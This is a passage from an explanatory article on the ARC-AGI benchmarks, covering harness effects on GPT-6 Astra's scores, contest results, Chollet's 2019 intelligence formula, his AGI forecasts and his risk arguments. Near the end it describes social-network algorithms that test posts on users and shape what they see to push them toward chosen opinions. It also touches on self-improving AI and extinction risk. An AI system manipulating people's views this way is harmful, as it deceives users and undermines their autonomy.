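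In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and found that OpenAI had been right about the size of the effect. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The Provider Adapter harness contains no advice about the games, so most of Astra's failures with the Standard harness probably came from losing track of its earlier work rather than from an inability to learn the games.

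The Standard score measures how well a model learns when it has to write down everything it will need later. Astra did this partly by inventing a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves. The foundation still reports this score, partly because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. But the score depends heavily on note-taking, so models trained to rely on retained reasoning are at a disadvantage.

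The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model learns with the memory features available to its customers. This is closer to the human test, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago, but it is less suitable for ranking companies because it also measures their memory software. The December results don't settle the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but has no reported Provider Adapter score to compare with Astra's 100%.

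Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this comparison itself, and gives the correct comparison as 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

### The ARC-AGI-3 contest and plans for ARC-AGI-4

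The foundation also ran an offline contest on ARC-AGI-3 and announced the results on 4 December, along with those for ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen came second, according to Faisal. In a preview contest in August 2025, a Tufa Labs entry had won with 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and otherwise largely searched by trial and error.

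The $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. The foundation considers the test beaten when a system matches human efficiency across all the private games, and the winning entry fell well short of that. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% but couldn't win the prize because the contest excludes online commercial models. Tufa Labs' score is slightly higher than Astra's 70.3% on the Standard harness, but the two are only roughly comparable because contestants can design their systems specifically for these games.

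The two contests drew 8,466 teams, up from 1,455 in 2025. The foundation awarded nearly $1 million, including about $450,000 to Chen. Entrants submitted 708 papers, up from 90. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors won the first prize for papers. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. ARC Prize had explained in September that games like those in ARC-AGI-3 can't test this because they have fixed rules and a definite goal. At the time, it was considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Scoring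 will be harder than before, because an invention has no answer grid to check it against and may have no human baseline.

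## What Chollet and his colleagues say about intelligence, AGI and risk

The three tests rest on a theory that Chollet published in 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A developer can make a program very skilled at a known task, such as chess, by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the program's score is little evidence of how it would handle a task new to both it and its developer. In 2025 he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

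### The 2019 formula

In simplified form, the intelligence a system shows on one task is

$$\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The full version averages over the different ways training might go, and then over all the tasks in a chosen range. The terms mean the following:

- **Value** is the weight the tester gives the task. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that don't matter to people.
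- **Skill** is the average score that counts as solving the task.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant, new information the system receives in training, relative to the size of the solution.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing if one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples perfectly.

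Chollet measures these shares by program length. The size of a solution is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If that program is 1,000 bits long, but specifying it would take only 900 bits for someone who had the untrained system, the system's priors are 0.1.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive term. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line: −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. That program is longer, so the simplest explanation of the past was not enough. (The paper's wording describes generalization difficulty as the part of the solution that training explains. Its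 formula calculates the part that training leaves unexplained, which is what the argument requires.)

Suppose three systems all learn to solve a task, with value and skill both set at 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

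The slow learner ends up as skilled as the fast one but gets half the score, because it had to be given much of the information more than once. The specialist is just as skilled, but its designers built in 95% of the solution, so it had almost nothing left to work out.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. Each puzzle is new, assumes only core knowledge so that priors stay roughly constant, and limits experience to about three examples.

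Language models don't fit this scheme well. *On the Measure of Intelligence* says that such a test shouldn't be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet clearly has more. It also says that developers shouldn't be able to "buy" a better score with unlimited training data, which is what a company does if it trains on millions of generated puzzles. By the paper's standards, a language model's ARC score probably overstates its intelligence.

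ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness. ARC Prize describes action efficiency as a measure of how much experience with a game a player needed, and GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people did. But the measure counts only experience gained during the game, not what Astra had learned in training. It also leaves out the years of experience that adult testers bring, some of it presumably with video games.

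*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet had claimed no more than that when he proposed his definition, writing that many definitions could be valid and that his was meant to be useful for research. But he insisted on measuring AI against people, and rejected Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's attempt to place all possible minds on one absolute scale.

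### The case for program synthesis

In his theory, Chollet distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces. With an ARC puzzle, the intelligence lies in whatever studies the examples and works out the rule, not in the finished rule. He concluded that researchers should work on systems that write programs.

Finding the right program is difficult because there are so many possible ones. With 100 basic operations, such as "find the largest shape" or "recolour it", there are 10 billion sequences of five operations. If a neural network could use the grids to pick the five most plausible operations at each step, only 3,125 sequences would remain. The network's quick pattern recognition would narrow the search, and the resulting program would be an exact rule that the system can check against the examples. But if the network leaves out an operation the puzzle needs, the search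 can't succeed.

Chollet's argument for this approach has shifted. In 2024 he argued that language models lacked program synthesis and needed it. By the time of ARC-AGI-3 he was emphasising efficiency, according to Summify's summary of an interview, *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*. In it he says that the focus on ever larger language models may be suboptimal, and that Ndea's research is a new branch of machine learning that could produce models closer to the optimum. This claim is easier to defend because it can be true even if language models reach AGI first.

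### "They're confusing skill and intelligence"

Chollet made his strongest claims about language models in June 2024, on the day the contest opened. In *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why larger models wouldn't soon solve ARC. Chollet replied that a language model is an "interpolative memory", and that a bigger one stores more programs, which makes it more skilful and useful but not more intelligent.

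Patel objected that people also need years of drilling before they can do mathematics. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory, because a new program has to be built from known pieces, but he said retrieving a program is much easier than building one. Patel also cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a grammar book and dictionary. That is harder to explain as retrieval, since the language wasn't in the training data.

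The best result on ARC at the time, 35%, came from a small language model built by Jack Cole. Chollet attributed the score to training on millions of generated puzzles and to test-time training, which let the model keep learning during the test. He said the model would score 1% or 2% without test-time training. He saw this continued learning as the key thing ordinary language models lacked.

Within a week, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the argument. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how he had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He ran the programs on the example pairs and selected answers from the programs that reproduced the example outputs. He also had the model revise some of its failed programs and gave it clearer descriptions of the grids. The method scored 50% on a sample of public puzzles, and about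 43% when the ARC Prize team later ran it on hidden ones. GPT-4o alone scored 5%.

Chollet welcomed the result as an example of what he had been advocating, with a language model guiding a search through programs. The method was a hybrid, as he said, because GPT-4o proposed programs and ordinary software checked them. But GPT-4o was an important part of it. Although it needed thousands of attempts, it wrote working programs for puzzles it had probably never seen, which a system that could only retrieve stored solutions shouldn't have been able to do.

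Later results fit his claim less well. He told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and o3 scored 87.5% six months later. He had said in advance that a high score wouldn't count if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles, but o3 had trained on about 300. Commercial models have since reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, in tests where they cannot run code.

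The claim can still hold if a model reasoning at length is itself searching for a program, as Chollet said of o3. But if every success by a language model counts as program synthesis, no test result could show that language models are enough. Chollet's narrower claim, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" has held up better (Chollet, 2025). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The big gains on ARC came from adding reasoning and further training to it.

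He also still argues that companies get their scores by spending heavily on computing power. In a news report that funkervogt reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he estimates that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" of dollars on it in 2025 to train for ARC-AGI-2. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. Confirming his estimate would require OpenAI's accounts.

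### Did OpenAI set back AGI?

In the same 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", as quoted by Afifi-Sabet (2026) in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He complained that OpenAI had led the major laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement over language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas.

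The first complaint is well supported. For instance, Chollet and others had to guess how o3 worked because OpenAI was secretive about it. The second depends on what the neglected ideas would have achieved, which nobody can measure. But language models from OpenAI and its competitors overtook the specialised systems on test after test that Chollet had designed to expose the language models' limits. That is hard to reconcile with a delay of five to ten years, unless the alternatives would have progressed even faster.

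TechRadar published the quotation again in October 2026, with a headline that left out its original context. By then Chollet had said that AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

### When he expects AGI

| Date | Chollet's forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Doubts that a language model will score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year |
| 2025 | AGI in about five years, down from about ten |
| February 2026 | AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about one year |
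| March 2026 | AGI in the early 2030s, around ARC-AGI-6 or 7 |
| September 2026 | AGI sooner than he had thought |

In 2024 Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to something truly new to it. He evidently thought the reasoning models met much of that condition, because in 2025 he halved his forecast to five years. The March 2026 forecast is about the same, since five years from 2025 is 2030. It also roughly matches the foundation's schedule. If ARC-AGI-4 appears in early 2027 and a new version follows each year, ARC-AGI-7 would arrive in 2030.

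The February forecast was conditional. The commenter z7, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quotes him as writing that scores would "go up fast" if big laboratories targeted the test directly. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness in September, about seven months after he wrote this and just over five months after the test came out. With the Standard harness, the best score was still 81.2% in December, so on that measure the year in his forecast isn't over yet.

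In response to Astra's result, Chollet said that progress was "twice as fast" as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which gives no new date. His willingness to revise the forecast counts in his favour, because he could have dismissed the score as more brute forcing. The revision also means that his earlier forecasts, in both 2024 and 2026, were too cautious.

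Later that month, Chollet suggested that science would depend increasingly on computing. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Musk responded by predicting that AI could outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028. Chollet's remark doesn't imply those dates.

### Kamradt and Knoop on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model as the start of an AGI era and quoted Kamradt as saying it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His statement covers only Astra's performance on that benchmark. In its own post, published the same day, the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and TNW reported that Knoop wrote "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

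The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But its definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as a person, and whether Astra does depends on which kind of efficiency one measures. Astra used fewer moves than people but cost far more, at about $342 a game. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to match a human brain's energy use would cost 0.067 cents a game. These figures aren't really comparable, because Astra's price also covers hardware and OpenAI's margin, but a fairer calculation would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

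Kamradt is mostly concerned with what a test can measure. He told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that the foundation turned to games because static benchmarks cannot measure how a system behaves when it has to interact with something. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules, which also limit what they can measure.

### Risk

Chollet is sceptical that AI could rapidly improve itself until it far exceeded human abilities. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always specialised for some range of problems. He also argued that it depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone has limited effect, and that most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary. His third argument was that self-improving systems already exist and don't show runaway growth. Science, for example, produces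 tools that help scientists, but it advances at a roughly steady rate because each discovery is harder than the last and researchers find it harder to coordinate as their numbers grow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, answered Chollet point by point that December. Chollet had relied on a theorem that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random selection from them. He added that humans reached the Moon with brains that evolved for a much narrower life, while chimpanzees, with fairly similar brains, did not. Chollet had also claimed that self-improving systems progress only steadily, and Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially.

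Yudkowsky's argument is stronger in the first exchange. In his 2019 paper, Chollet uses the theorem to make the narrower point that any learner needs some built-in assumptions, and he accepts that machines could exceed human intelligence. The second exchange is more evenly matched. Economic growth refutes the claim that such systems can't grow exponentially, but growth of a few percent a year isn't an explosion, and bottlenecks like those Chollet describes could still slow an AI that was improving itself.

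In his 2018 essay *What worries me about AI*, Chollet described a different danger, which is that companies and governments can use AI to manipulate people. A social network records what its users read and how they react, and it controls what they see next. Its algorithm can therefore test posts on users and adjust what it shows them until they move towards a chosen opinion. For example, it might show them other people's approval when they express the desired view and hide that approval when they don't. Chollet proposed letting users set the goals of the algorithms that select their information. His argument doesn't require AGI, or even very capable AI, so his doubts about language models don't weaken it.

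In 2023 Chollet wrote on Twitter that no existing AI model or technique could pose an extinction risk, even if one extrapolated its abilities far into the future by scaling it up. He thought so partly because he believed that scaling produces skill without intelligence. He has since accepted that AI systems can adapt to new problems and has twice moved his AGI forecast earlier, so the argument is weaker than when he made it. The bottlenecks he described in 2017 don't depend on his belief about scaling. The foundation is now considering how to measure recursive self-improvement, which may eventually produce evidence on those bottlenecks.
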